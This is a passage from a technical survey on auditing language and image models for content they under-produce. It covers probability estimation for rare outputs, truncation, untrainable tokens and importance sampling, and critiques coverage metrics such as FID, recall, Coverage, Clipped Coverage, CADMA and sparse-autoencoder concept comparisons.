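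A dialect's 1% share can lower a passage's score by at most 4.6 points. If 200-word passages in the dialect score 60 points lower than their counterparts, about 55 points need another explanation. Either the model predicts the dialect badly, or the dialect is harder for any model to predict, perhaps because its spelling varies. Testing a second model trained mainly on the dialect would help to decide between these explanations. If it predicts the passages much better, the problem is in the first model. Even a good score wouldn't show that a model ever starts writing in the dialect unprompted.

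Subjects are easier to compare because an auditor can often do so by changing one word. If a model continues "The chapel stood in a village in" with "France" 8% of the time and "Wales" 0.2% of the time, the ratio of France to Wales is 40 to 1. If that ratio is 10 to 1 in the reference texts, the model under-produces Wales fourfold relative to France, at least in that sentence.

Low scores may also reflect a general weakness with rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences from that output and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models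 gave most test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences.

The average shortfall in log probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described in the first section, so it is above zero for any imperfect model. This doesn't mean that rare sentences must have the largest shortfall, and it doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. LeBrun and colleagues found that much of it went to garbled sentences, which they made by randomly swapping, deleting and inserting tokens. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off.

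Those models were small, and the artificial language was probably simpler than English. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) similarly compares models' predictions on real text with how often each token actually came next. Even the largest models tested deviated from those frequencies at the end of training. An auditor who finds a low score for one dialect or subject should therefore check whether equally rare texts of other kinds score just as low.

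### Wordings, prompts and hidden probabilities

The formula gives the probability of one exact text, but auditors usually care about an idea. Suppose a model expresses idea A in 10% of its answers, spread evenly over 50 wordings, and idea B in 1% of its answers, always in the same words. Each wording of A has a probability of 0.2%, so B's only wording is five times as probable as any wording of A, although the model expresses A ten times as often. Adding up the probabilities of several distinct complete answers that express an idea gives a minimum for the idea's probability, and this minimum rises as the auditor adds more wordings. The problem is smallest for names, dates and multiple-choice answers, which have few variants.

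Every score also depends on the prompt. The prompt "Name a Welsh festival" might raise the probability of "Eis" from 0.001 to 0.4. If an auditor scores bare text without the markers that normally surround a chatbot's answer, the scores apply to a situation that users never encounter.

When a model reasons before answering, the answer's probability depends on that reasoning. The auditor therefore has to sample many pieces of reasoning, calculate the answer's probability after each one, and average those probabilities.

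Many commercial interfaces hide token probabilities or show only those of the top few tokens. Outside auditors must then either count samples, using the 3/*n* bound if the output never appears, or study an open model that may behave differently. Image generators also lack a comparable token-by-token calculation, which is one reason auditors try inversion on them.

### When a small probability becomes zero

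Most scoring programs use the model's full distribution, but the product people use may truncate it. Under top-*p* sampling with *p* = 0.9, a few famous festivals could easily account for 0.9 of the probability, which would exclude "Eis". The probability of the answer "Eisteddfod" would then be exactly zero, not 0.00053.

Long texts normally score zero. At the 8% cut-off rate that Garcés Arias and colleagues found for this setting, a 20-token passage would have a 19% chance of containing no cut-off tokens if each token were cut off independently, and a 100-token passage would have a chance of only about 1 in 4,000. A score of zero for a whole article is therefore weak evidence about its subject. Comparing the share of tokens cut off in different groups of texts is more informative, as is checking whether the cut-off tokens include a word that every wording of the idea needs.

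An auditor who can calculate an answer's probability with and without truncation can tell why the answer is missing. If the probability is modest in the full distribution but zero after the product's truncation, changing the sampling settings would allow the product to generate the answer. If the probability is negligible in both cases, the cause is the model or the prompt.

### Tokens that can never rank first

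At a temperature of zero, a model writes the token with the highest score, so a token that can never rank first can never appear. Such tokens can exist because of how the last layer computes scores. The model condenses the text so far into a vector *h*, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each token has a vector *w* of the same length, and its score is the dot product *w*·*h*. If one token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is always the same weighted average of their scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one other token always scores as high or higher.

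In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call these tokens unargmaxable. For each token, they searched for a vector *h* that would make that token the most probable. If a quick search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such a vector or proves that none exists. They found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models, all from one family. Most of these tokens were single characters or noise. One of the two word fragments was "erecti", which came mainly from misspellings and rare clinical terms.

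Grivas and colleagues warn that under-represented groups could in principle vanish from a model's outputs this way, but there is no sign of this in the tokens they found. Random sampling can still draw an unargmaxable token unless truncation has removed it.

More recent work focuses less on what the last layer can express than on what it can learn. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a vector of only two numbers is enough to let every token rank first. If the tokens' vectors point in different directions around a circle, each token ranks first when *h* points in its direction. But during training, the correction signal passes back through the same narrow layer, and they measured that it loses 95–99% of its size on the way. They then trained a small model on a toy language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The model learned the pattern when the language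 had 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared in about 300 places.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the last layer as partly limiting what models can express in practice, but *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* calculates that a layer of the same width could match the frequencies in its sample of real text far more closely than the trained models did. This result fits Godey and Artzi's view that the difficulty lies in training, but doesn't prove it.

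### Tokens that the model barely learned

A more common problem begins with the tokenizer. Developers usually build it separately from the model, often from a different collection of text, so its vocabulary may contain tokens that rarely occur in the model's training data. Training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of the others, so nothing raises the score of a token that never comes next.

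*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched for such tokens by using the models' weights to select the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then testing those candidates with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely. A token counted as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. Typically, 0.1–1% of the vocabulary met this criterion. Llama 3 8B had 556 such tokens, while GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10, probably in part because its tokenizer and the model were trained on the same data. Some vocabularies also contain tokens that the tokenizer never produces from any text, usually because of a configuration error.

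The problem persists in newer models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of it in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and tested every token in ten open models. When asked to repeat each token, the models failed on between 6.8% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 9.6% (Mistral-7B) of their vocabularies. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, largely because any token a model didn't copy exactly at the first attempt counted as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo counted only tokens whose probability stayed very low.

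Most of these failures seem to come from reading the token rather than writing it. Tang and colleagues replaced each faulty token in the input with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. On average, this fixed 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test, so the models could already write that text.

A model that can't choose a particular token can usually spell the same word with other tokens, so this is a much smaller loss than being unable to write a text. Of the Qwen3.8-27B tokens that failed at least one of Tang and colleagues' tests, 5% had text that no combination of healthy tokens could spell. These were short units or single bytes.

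### How often an output arises across many inputs

A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and an output that is nearly impossible after most of them may be likely after a few. The output's overall probability is its average probability over all the prompts, which is hard to estimate when only one prompt in a million makes the output likely.

Wu and Hilton's rare-token tests, mentioned in the first section, are a simple version of this problem. They measured how often models with one, two or four layers ranked a target token first as the next token, using inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. The inputs came from eight recipes, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each recipe and model, Wu and Hilton ran 2<sup>32</sup> inputs (about 4.3 billion) to closely approximate the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and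 10<sup>−5</sup>. Each estimation method was then limited to 2<sup>16</sup> runs (65,536), in which even the most common target would rank first less than once on average.

Importance sampling, one of the two approaches they tested, draws inputs from a skewed distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the skew. Let *p*(*x*) be the ordinary probability of an input *x*, let *g*(*x*) be its probability in the skewed distribution, and let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the input produces the target and 0 if not. Then

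P(target) = ∑ *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = ∑ *g*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*).

The second sum is the average of *p*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) × *I*(*x*) over inputs drawn from the skewed distribution. Suppose a model produces the target if and only if the input contains a certain word, which ordinarily appears in one input in a million. If the auditor puts the word in half of the inputs and changes nothing else, each hit counts as 10<sup>−6</sup>/0.5 = 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Half of the inputs are hits, so the average is 10<sup>−6</sup>, the true probability. A thousand runs give this answer to within about 3%, while plain sampling would need a billion runs for the same precision.

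Finding the right way to skew the inputs is difficult, and Wu and Hilton tested two methods. The first estimates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more common there. The second takes a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, changing one token at a time, so it can find helpful combinations of tokens. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

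The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without finding an input that produces the target. Its main version records the model's internal vector just before the last layer for *n* random inputs. It splits each vector into a part that points towards the target and a remainder, then joins every first part to every remainder to make *n*² artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would rank the target first. About 65,000 recorded vectors give some 4 billion combinations.

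The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If each part is extreme in one input in 10,000, independence implies that both are extreme in one in 100 million, but the true figure is one in 10,000 if they always become extreme together.

Importance sampling performed best, followed by the method of recombining vectors. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, using the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic scrambling function. No search could find an input that gives a chosen output, but one could still estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

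### Why a search can return zero

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu returned to the same test and found that importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest targets. Inputs that fail to produce the target add nothing to the average, so if the search never finds one that succeeds, the estimate is zero whatever the true probability is. This search is hard because text can only change a whole token at a time.

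Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite score when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu replaced the rule with one that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment.

They also proposed an estimator that works on internal vectors instead of text. It draws a large set of vectors from a distribution fitted to real ones, discards those that come least close to making the model rank the target first, then copies the survivors and moves the copies slightly. It repeats this until the target ranks first, then multiplies the fractions that survived each round to estimate the probability. If a tenth survived each time, nine rounds would reach a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>. The estimator seldom returns zero, but some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond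 to any possible text.

The best estimator depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises underestimates. Wu and Hilton's rule gives a penalty of *t*/*e* − ln(*t*/*e*) − 1, where *t* is the true probability and *e* the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Under this rule, recombining vectors beat the new estimator because recombining tends to guess too high. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors equally on a logarithmic scale, the new estimator did better on all three models. The rarest targets are a weak test of any method, because their "true" probabilities are also uncertain. At a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four hits, which leaves the "true" value uncertain by about half.

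In an audit of absences, underestimating a probability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it suggests an omission that isn't there. A zero from a failed search looks just like a structural absence. An auditor who wants to claim that a model almost never produces something should therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate. If even that method gives a tiny probability, the claim is fairly safe.

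Both studies are far from a real audit. They used models with at most four layers, inputs of independently drawn tokens, and single-token targets. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

Researchers have begun to estimate the probability of whole answers. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An auditor could try the same method for a missing subject and use a second model to judge which answers mention it, so nobody would have to list the possible wordings. But each weight would be a product of ratios, one for each token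 in the answer. Over hundreds of tokens, these products can differ enormously between answers, so a few answers may largely determine the estimate.

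## How distribution-coverage metrics work and when they mislead

Image generators have no token probabilities to multiply, so auditors commonly collect thousands of generated images and thousands of real ones, turn both sets into embeddings, and score how well the generated set covers the real one. Auditors don't have to name the missing content in advance, but the scores can mislead. One of the best-known scores can rise when content disappears.

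### One distance for two kinds of failure

The most widely used score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It takes embeddings from Inception, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and summarises each set of images by the mean of its embeddings and by how much they vary. It then measures the distance between two bell curves with those means and variations, so lower is better. If an embedding were a single number, FID would be

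(*μ*<sub>real</sub> − *μ*<sub>gen</sub>)² + (*σ*<sub>real</sub> − *σ*<sub>gen</sub>)²,

where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation.

Suppose half of the real images have an embedding of 0 and the other half have 2, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. A model that produces only the first kind has a mean and standard deviation of 0, so its FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Another model produces both kinds in the right proportions, but every output's embedding is too high by 1.41, so its FID is 1.41² + 0, which is also about 2. FID therefore gives nearly the same score to a model that omits half of the content and one that produces all of it slightly wrong.

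A model could even get a perfect FID without producing either kind. If its outputs are −1, 1 and 3, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, their mean and standard deviation are both 1, the same as the real data's, so the distance is zero. Inception's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so an exact match like this is unlikely, but FID still compares only means and variation.

FID is still the standard metric. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator that makes an image in one step. The paper compares it with about two dozen others, mainly by FID, and its appendix reports measures that separate quality from variety.

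Other single distances are just as ambiguous. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) compared 500 brain scans from a diffusion model with 500 real ones. On the distance it used, the generated scans scored 0.073, and real scans of other people scored 0. The 0.073 could mean that the generated scans looked wrong or that they lacked variety. A separate measure showed that lack of variety was a large part of the problem. The generated scans covered only 38% of the real ones, while the real scans of other people covered 97%.

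### Precision, recall and the Coverage score

Precision and recall measure quality and coverage separately. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, so it falls when quality is poor. Recall is the share of real images that resemble something the model makes, so it should fall when content is missing.

Both need a rule for what counts as resembling. The usual one draws a neighbourhood around each example, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*N*</sub> be the embeddings of the real examples and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*M*</sub> those of the generated ones. Let *d*<sub>*k*</sub>(*y*<sub>*j*</sub>) be the distance from *y*<sub>*j*</sub> to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other generated examples. Then

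k-NN recall = the share of real *x*<sub>*i*</sub> for which some *y*<sub>*j*</sub> satisfies |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*j*</sub>| ≤ *d*<sub>*k*</sub>(*y*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed the Coverage score, capitalised here to distinguish it from the coverage of a survey frame. It draws the neighbourhoods around the real examples instead:

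Coverage = the share of real *x*<sub>*i*</sub> for which some *y*<sub>*j*</sub> satisfies |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*j*</sub>| ≤ *d*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *d*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the distance from *x*<sub>*i*</sub> to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other real examples. The two formulas differ only in whose neighbours set the radius.

One advantage of Coverage is that a simple formula gives the score a perfect model would get. A perfect model's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from real examples, so if the two sets are the same size, each near neighbour of a real example is about equally likely to be real or generated. The example goes uncovered only if its *k* nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real, which happens with a probability of about (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *k* = 5 that is 3%, so a perfect model scores about 0.97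 on any kind of data. The real brain scans in the study by Nishankar and colleagues scored 0.970. No such formula exists for k-NN recall. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, k-NN recall was only 0.67.

### How recall can rise when content disappears

Suppose embeddings are points on a line, *k* is 1, and the real examples are at 1, 6 and 11. A model that produces 0, 0.1, 5, 5.1, 10 and 10.1 has an output close to each real example. But its outputs come in pairs 0.1 apart, so each generated point's neighbourhood has a radius of only 0.1. None of these neighbourhoods contains a real point, so k-NN recall is 0. The real points are 5 apart, so their neighbourhoods have a radius of 5. Each contains a generated point, so Coverage is 1.

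If we keep only the outputs 0 and 5, the model produces nothing near 11. These outputs are 5 apart, so their radii grow from 0.1 to 5. Their neighbourhoods now contain the real points 1 and 6, so k-NN recall rises to 2/3 even though the model has lost a whole mode. Coverage falls to 2/3 because the real points' radii haven't changed and no output lies within 5 of the real point at 11.

Thinning out the pairs and removing the mode separately shows which change causes the rise:

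| Generated points | k-NN recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 5, 5.1, 10, 10.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 (pairs thinned out) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.1, 5, 5.1 (mode removed) | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0, 5 (both) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Thinning out the pairs raises recall from 0 to 1 without changing the kinds of output. Removing the mode either lowers recall or leaves it at 0. The rise therefore comes entirely from the larger radii, and it is big enough to hide the loss of the mode.

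Strange outputs also raise recall, because an image unlike any other gets a very large neighbourhood. Naeem and colleagues set aside the most atypical faces and bedrooms generated by a GAN, many of them distorted, and gradually put them back. This raised recall by more than 11% for the faces and 15% for the bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Nishankar and colleagues found the same reversal in their brain scans. They removed 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of the generated scans, and calculated recall and coverage from each of the 12 layers of a network trained on medical images. As they removed more scans, recall tended to rise at all 12 layers, going from 0.086 to 0.308 at the fourth. Coverage fell at every layer, going from 0.384 to 0.152 at the fourth.

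The experiment is good evidence against recall but weaker evidence for Coverage. Nishankar and colleagues call the removal mode dropping, but they removed scans at random rather than by kind, so every kind became scarcer. Removing generated scans can't raise Coverage, and here it would have lowered Coverage even for a perfect model. With *N* real and *M* generated examples, the chance that a perfect model leaves a real example uncovered is about (*N*/(*N* + *M*))<sup>*k*</sup>. Cutting the generated set from 500 to 100 while keeping 500 real scans raises this chance from 3% to 40%, so Coverage would drop from 0.97 to 0.60.

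A fairer test keeps the number of outputs fixed and changes only what they contain. Naeem and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, gradually replacing the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Coverage fell steadily, whereas recall showed no loss of variety until zeros made up more than 90% of the set.

### Sanity checks that every metric failed

Coverage also has faults. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested 12 metrics, six for quality and six for variety, on 15 simple checks with artificial data. Some checks have more than one criterion, such as moving in the right direction and reaching the right value, so each metric has 30 pass-or-fail results. Every metric failed many. Of the six variety metrics, Coverage and Recall Cover, a stricter relative, did best with 13 passes each. K-NN recall passed 9.

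In one of the checks that all 12 failed, the real and generated data were completely different in one dimension and identical in many others. The metrics add up differences over all dimensions, so the many matching dimensions masked the one that differed. A model that draws churches faithfully but leaves out the people in front of them could get a good score for the same reason.

In another check, the real data formed two separate clusters and the generated data formed one wide cluster that spanned both. Räisä and colleagues call this mode collapse, although the model blurs the two modes rather than favouring one. None of the six variety metrics behaved as it should.

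Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't establish whether a model is good in absolute terms, but can still be useful for comparing models if the auditor checks whether the data has features that make the chosen metric fail. Tests of the metrics on artificial data are easier to interpret but less realistic. A metric that fails some of these tests may still work on photographs, but real data can also combine several of the difficulties that the tests isolate.

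### Counting neighbours and matching pairs

Coverage scores are too high when a few outputs cover many real examples. On the line with real points at 1, 6 and 11, a model that produced only 6 would get the maximum score of 1, because 6 is within 5 of all three points. Two newer metrics address this problem.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) counts the generated examples in each real example's neighbourhood, rather than only checking whether there is at least one. The neighbourhood contains the example's *k* nearest real neighbours, so a faithful model should put about *k* outputs there too. If it contains *c* outputs, the real example scores *c*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1. With *k* = 5, a single output scores 0.2 instead of full credit. The maximum stops a surplus of outputs in one place from making up for a shortage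 in another.

The average of these scores is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect model scores only about 0.75 when *k* = 5 due to chance variation. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculated what a perfect model would score if noise replaced a share *x* of its outputs, and defined Clipped Coverage by rescaling the average so that this score becomes 1 − *x*. A Clipped Coverage of 0.4 means that the outputs cover the real data as well as a mixture of 40% real examples and 60% noise would, not that 60% of the content is missing.

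Salvy and colleagues, who created Clipped Coverage, also ran the checks designed by Räisä and colleagues. Clipped Coverage passed 14 of the 30 criteria, only one more than Coverage, but Salvy and colleagues dispute four of the failures. In two, a perfect model scored 0.947 and 0.941 when the criterion required at least 0.95. In the other two, the score fell when a model produced modes absent from the real data. Salvy and colleagues consider that fall correct, because those outputs replace ones that should have gone to real modes.

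Clipped Coverage can also rise while a model's range narrows. Some GANs let users restrict the random inputs to typical values, which makes the images look better but vary less. When Salvy and colleagues examined bedrooms from one such GAN, moderate restriction raised Clipped Coverage because common kinds of bedroom that had been thinly covered became fully covered. Stronger restriction lowered it because many real bedrooms lost all their generated neighbours. With *k* = 5, a real image's score rises by 0.6 when it goes from two generated neighbours to five and falls by 0.2 when it loses its only one, so one such gain offsets three such losses. An auditor looking for absences should also report how many real images have no generated neighbours.

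*CADMA* (2026) pairs real examples with generated ones. A generated example can be paired with any real one whose neighbourhood contains it, but each example can belong to only one pair. The score is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real examples. The real and generated sets must be the same size.

For example, suppose the real points are 1, 2, 3, 21, 22 and 23, *k* is 1, and a model produces the value 2 once and the value 22 five times. Every real point has an output within its radius of 1, so Coverage is perfect. But the single 2 can pair with only one real point in the first cluster, and the five 22s can pair with only the three in the second, which gives four pairs out of six, a score of 0.67. The lower score is more accurate because the first cluster contains half of the real points but gets only a sixth of the outputs.

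*CADMA* defines mode dropping as the difference between Coverage and its own score, here 0.33. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it includes only places where the model produces something but too little, and excludes real examples with no generated neighbour. In one experiment, six of seven modes gradually shrank and then vanished, and the mode-dropping figure rose at first but fell back once they were gone. An auditor looking for content that has completely disappeared should therefore use the overall score instead.

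The table gives each metric's average error in four tests. Researchers shifted or replaced content in known steps, so they knew what the score should be. An error of 0.2 means the metric was off by 20 points out of 100.

| Metric | Neighbourhoods drawn around | How a real example counts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN recall | Generated examples | Fully, if it lies in any neighbourhood | 0.213 |
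| Coverage | Real examples | Fully, if its neighbourhood contains any output | 0.209 |
| Clipped Coverage | Real examples | In proportion to the outputs nearby, up to *k* | 0.035 |
| *CADMA* | Real examples | Fully, if it can be paired with an output of its own | 0.027 |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the last method, and the method's lead over Clipped Coverage is small. Clipped Coverage did slightly better in one of the four tests. The gap between these two and the older metrics is much larger and harder to attribute to the choice of tests. However, all four tests involved large omissions. In one, nine of ten classes of photograph gradually disappeared. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well either metric detects a small omission.

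### Locating the gap

The calculations behind a single score can help identify what is missing, which the score alone doesn't do. *CADMA* compared photographs with 25,000 images from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN from 2022, and sorted the photographs by whether they had no generated neighbours, too few or too many. Old-style aircraft and roosters had none, bat-like aircraft and ostrich-like birds had too few, and red cars had too many.

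Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, give every example a value that shows how far the model under- or over-produces things like it. If *p*(*x*) is the density of the real data at *x* and *q*(*x*) is the density of the model's outputs there, the relative density ratio is

*p*(*x*) / {½[*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]}.

One way to measure coverage is to divide a type of content's share of the real data, *p*, by the average of *p* and its share of the model's outputs, *q*. This ratio is 1 where the two shares match, close to 0 where the model produces far too much of the content, and 2 where it produces none. Content that makes up 0.5% of the real data and 0.1% of the outputs has a ratio of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The simpler ratio *p*/*q* is infinite for anything the model never produces, which makes it hard to estimate.

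Xu and colleagues train a neural network on both sets to estimate the ratio. In an equal mix of real and generated examples, the ratio at *x* is twice the probability that an example there is real. If the real examples are labelled with attributes, such as age or hair colour for faces, the auditor can check which attributes go with high ratios. Without these labels, the auditor can compare the two sets concept by concept.

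Xu and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits, celebrity faces and data on gut bacteria. Even models with realistic and varied outputs concentrated on particular regions of the data.

Unlike an overall score, the ratio doesn't shrink when the missing group is small. A group the model never produces has a ratio of 2 whether it makes up 20% of the real data or 0.2%. But the network's estimates are least reliable for small groups, because it has few examples to learn from. It can also memorise the real examples it trains on and give them all high ratios, so the auditor should calculate the ratios on real examples that were not used in training.

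### Embeddings, sample sizes and reference sets

All of these methods measure distances between embeddings, so the choice of embedding can greatly change the result. Naeem and colleagues scored a model that generates recordings of spoken digits by first converting the recordings into images of the sound. Coverage was 0.020 when they used a network trained on photographs to produce the embeddings, and 0.653 when they used a similar network with random weights. The recordings were of poor quality but included many different digits, so Naeem and colleagues consider 0.020 a severe underestimate.

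The choice of network matters within a specialist field too. A network trained on medical images could tell real brain scans from generated ones fairly well, scoring 0.819 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Inception scored only 0.555. But specialist training doesn't always help. Nishankar and colleagues also cite research in which rankings of medical image generators matched experts' rankings more closely when they were based on networks trained on everyday photographs than on networks trained on radiology images. The choice of layer matters as well. When Nishankar's team removed 80% of the generated scans, Coverage fell by 0.376 at the first layer but by only 0.038 at the tenth and eleventh.

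An auditor can test an embedding before relying on it. If the concern is that a model leaves people out of church pictures, the auditor can copy a set of real church photographs, remove the ones with people from the copy, and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, a good score for the model would not show whether it leaves people out.

Researchers have tested these metrics mainly on images and tables of numbers, and *CADMA* describes its behaviour on text as unexplored. With an embedding that groups texts by subject, a model could get a perfect score for covering every subject in the reference texts, even if it wrote about them all in the same dialect.

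Sample size also affects the scores. Nishankar and colleagues found that FID varied by a factor of 2.52 over a twentyfold range of sample sizes. Coverage rises as an auditor generates more outputs, because each real example is more likely to have a generated one nearby. Räisä and colleagues found that the number of real examples affected all 12 metrics, many of them even at around 10,000 examples. Scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same numbers of real and generated examples.

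A reference set can also have many examples but little variety. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same, so 500 slices from a few patients show far less variety than 500 slices from 500 patients. When Nishankar and colleagues took real slices in the order of their file names, they got scans from only some of the hospitals, and detected a difference between two sets of real scans. When they used one slice per person, the difference disappeared. An auditor who compared a model with a reference set selected by file name order could mistake a difference between hospitals for an omission by the model.

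### Why a rare group barely moves the score

Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the real images and an otherwise perfect model stops producing it. In a set of 10,000 real images, 50 belong to the group. Each real image contributes 1/10,000 to Coverage, so if generated images still cover the other 9,950, losing the whole group lowers the score from 1 to no less than 0.995. The drop is smaller if similar images from other groups cover some of the 50.

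The same limit applies to the pairing method, because losing 50 outputs can break at most 50 pairs. With *k* = 5, Clipped Coverage also falls by about half a point if the model replaces the missing group with more of everything else. If noise replaces the group, the metric's rescaling can double the fall.

Chance alone can move a coverage score by more than half a point. When Salvy and colleagues repeated a test on different sets of 50,000 images, Clipped Coverage had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points. With that much variation, an auditor would need roughly 22 independent sets of 50,000 images from each of two model versions, or more than a million images per version, to distinguish a half-point drop from chance.

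Salvy and colleagues report that Clipped Coverage reacts to a missing group that makes up just 0.00125% of the real images. But their real set had about 20,000 images, so that share would be a quarter of one image, and the figure is probably a mistake. They added photographs of trucks to the real set in small steps and changed nothing else, which makes even a tiny fall in the score visible, but an auditor comparing two models can't hold everything else constant in this way.

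The loss is much easier to find by looking for the group directly. If the auditor can recognise the group in the model's outputs, 600 outputs without it would be fair evidence of under-production (0.995<sup>600</sup> ≈ 0.05), as with the 150 church pictures in the first section. If only the real images have labels, the auditor can calculate Coverage separately for each group. The missing group's score would then fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, compared with a half-point drop in the overall score, unless the embedding places the group's images so close to another group's that generated images of the other group cover them.

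## Finding absences that nobody listed in advance

An auditor can search directly only for missing groups they have already thought of. Several newer methods instead compare two sets of images or texts, usually one real and one generated, and return the kinds of content that are more common in one than in the other. Distances between embeddings alone can't do this because, as *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, they measure how much two texts or datasets differ without describing how.

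### Splitting embeddings into concepts

An image's embedding usually has hundreds of numbers, and each kind of content, such as fences or people, shifts many of them at once in its own pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a very long list of such patterns. It is trained to rebuild each embedding as a sum of just a few of them. The embedding of a church photograph might be three parts stone tower, two parts cloudy sky and one part fence, with every other pattern at zero. Researchers call the patterns concepts and the amounts activations. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, but someone has to look at the images that activate a concept to see what it represents.

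In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts to look for omissions. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, the web collection on which their four image models had trained, and prompted each model with the captions, so every real image had a generated counterpart from each model. They turned all the images into embeddings with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, and ran the embeddings through the autoencoder. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn a different list of concepts each time they train, so the team made the list more stable by requiring every concept to be a weighted average of real images' embeddings.

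Let *R* be a concept's average activation in the real images and *G* its average in the generated ones. Its score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>*R* − *G*</sup>).

The score is 0.5 if the averages match. Bohacek and colleagues count a concept as suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and as exaggerated if it scores above 0.9.

### What four image models suppressed

All four models suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them. The table shows this as skewness, which is negative when the scores have a longer tail on the suppressed side.

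| Model | Skewness of the scores | Correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.40 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky | −0.23 | 0.46 |

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white space on documents, while wood textures and palm trees were among the exaggerated ones. All the models left out the white space, even when the caption specified it, but only Kandinsky left out pans.

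The method may partly explain why the results lean towards suppressed rather than exaggerated concepts. Because every concept is an average of real images, something that appears only in generated images has no concept of its own, so the autoencoder can't record it as exaggerated.

The correlations suggest that blind spots depend heavily on the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores account for about two-thirds of the variation in its close relative's (0.82² ≈ 0.67), but only about a fifth of the variation in PixArt's or Kandinsky's. Even a fifth may be too high, because the same real images go into every model's scores. A chance excess of bird feeders in those images would make all four models appear to suppress bird feeders. These models are old, and the low correlations are a reason not to assume that current generators have the same gaps. An auditor can repeat the test on a current generator,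 since the test requires only the generated images.

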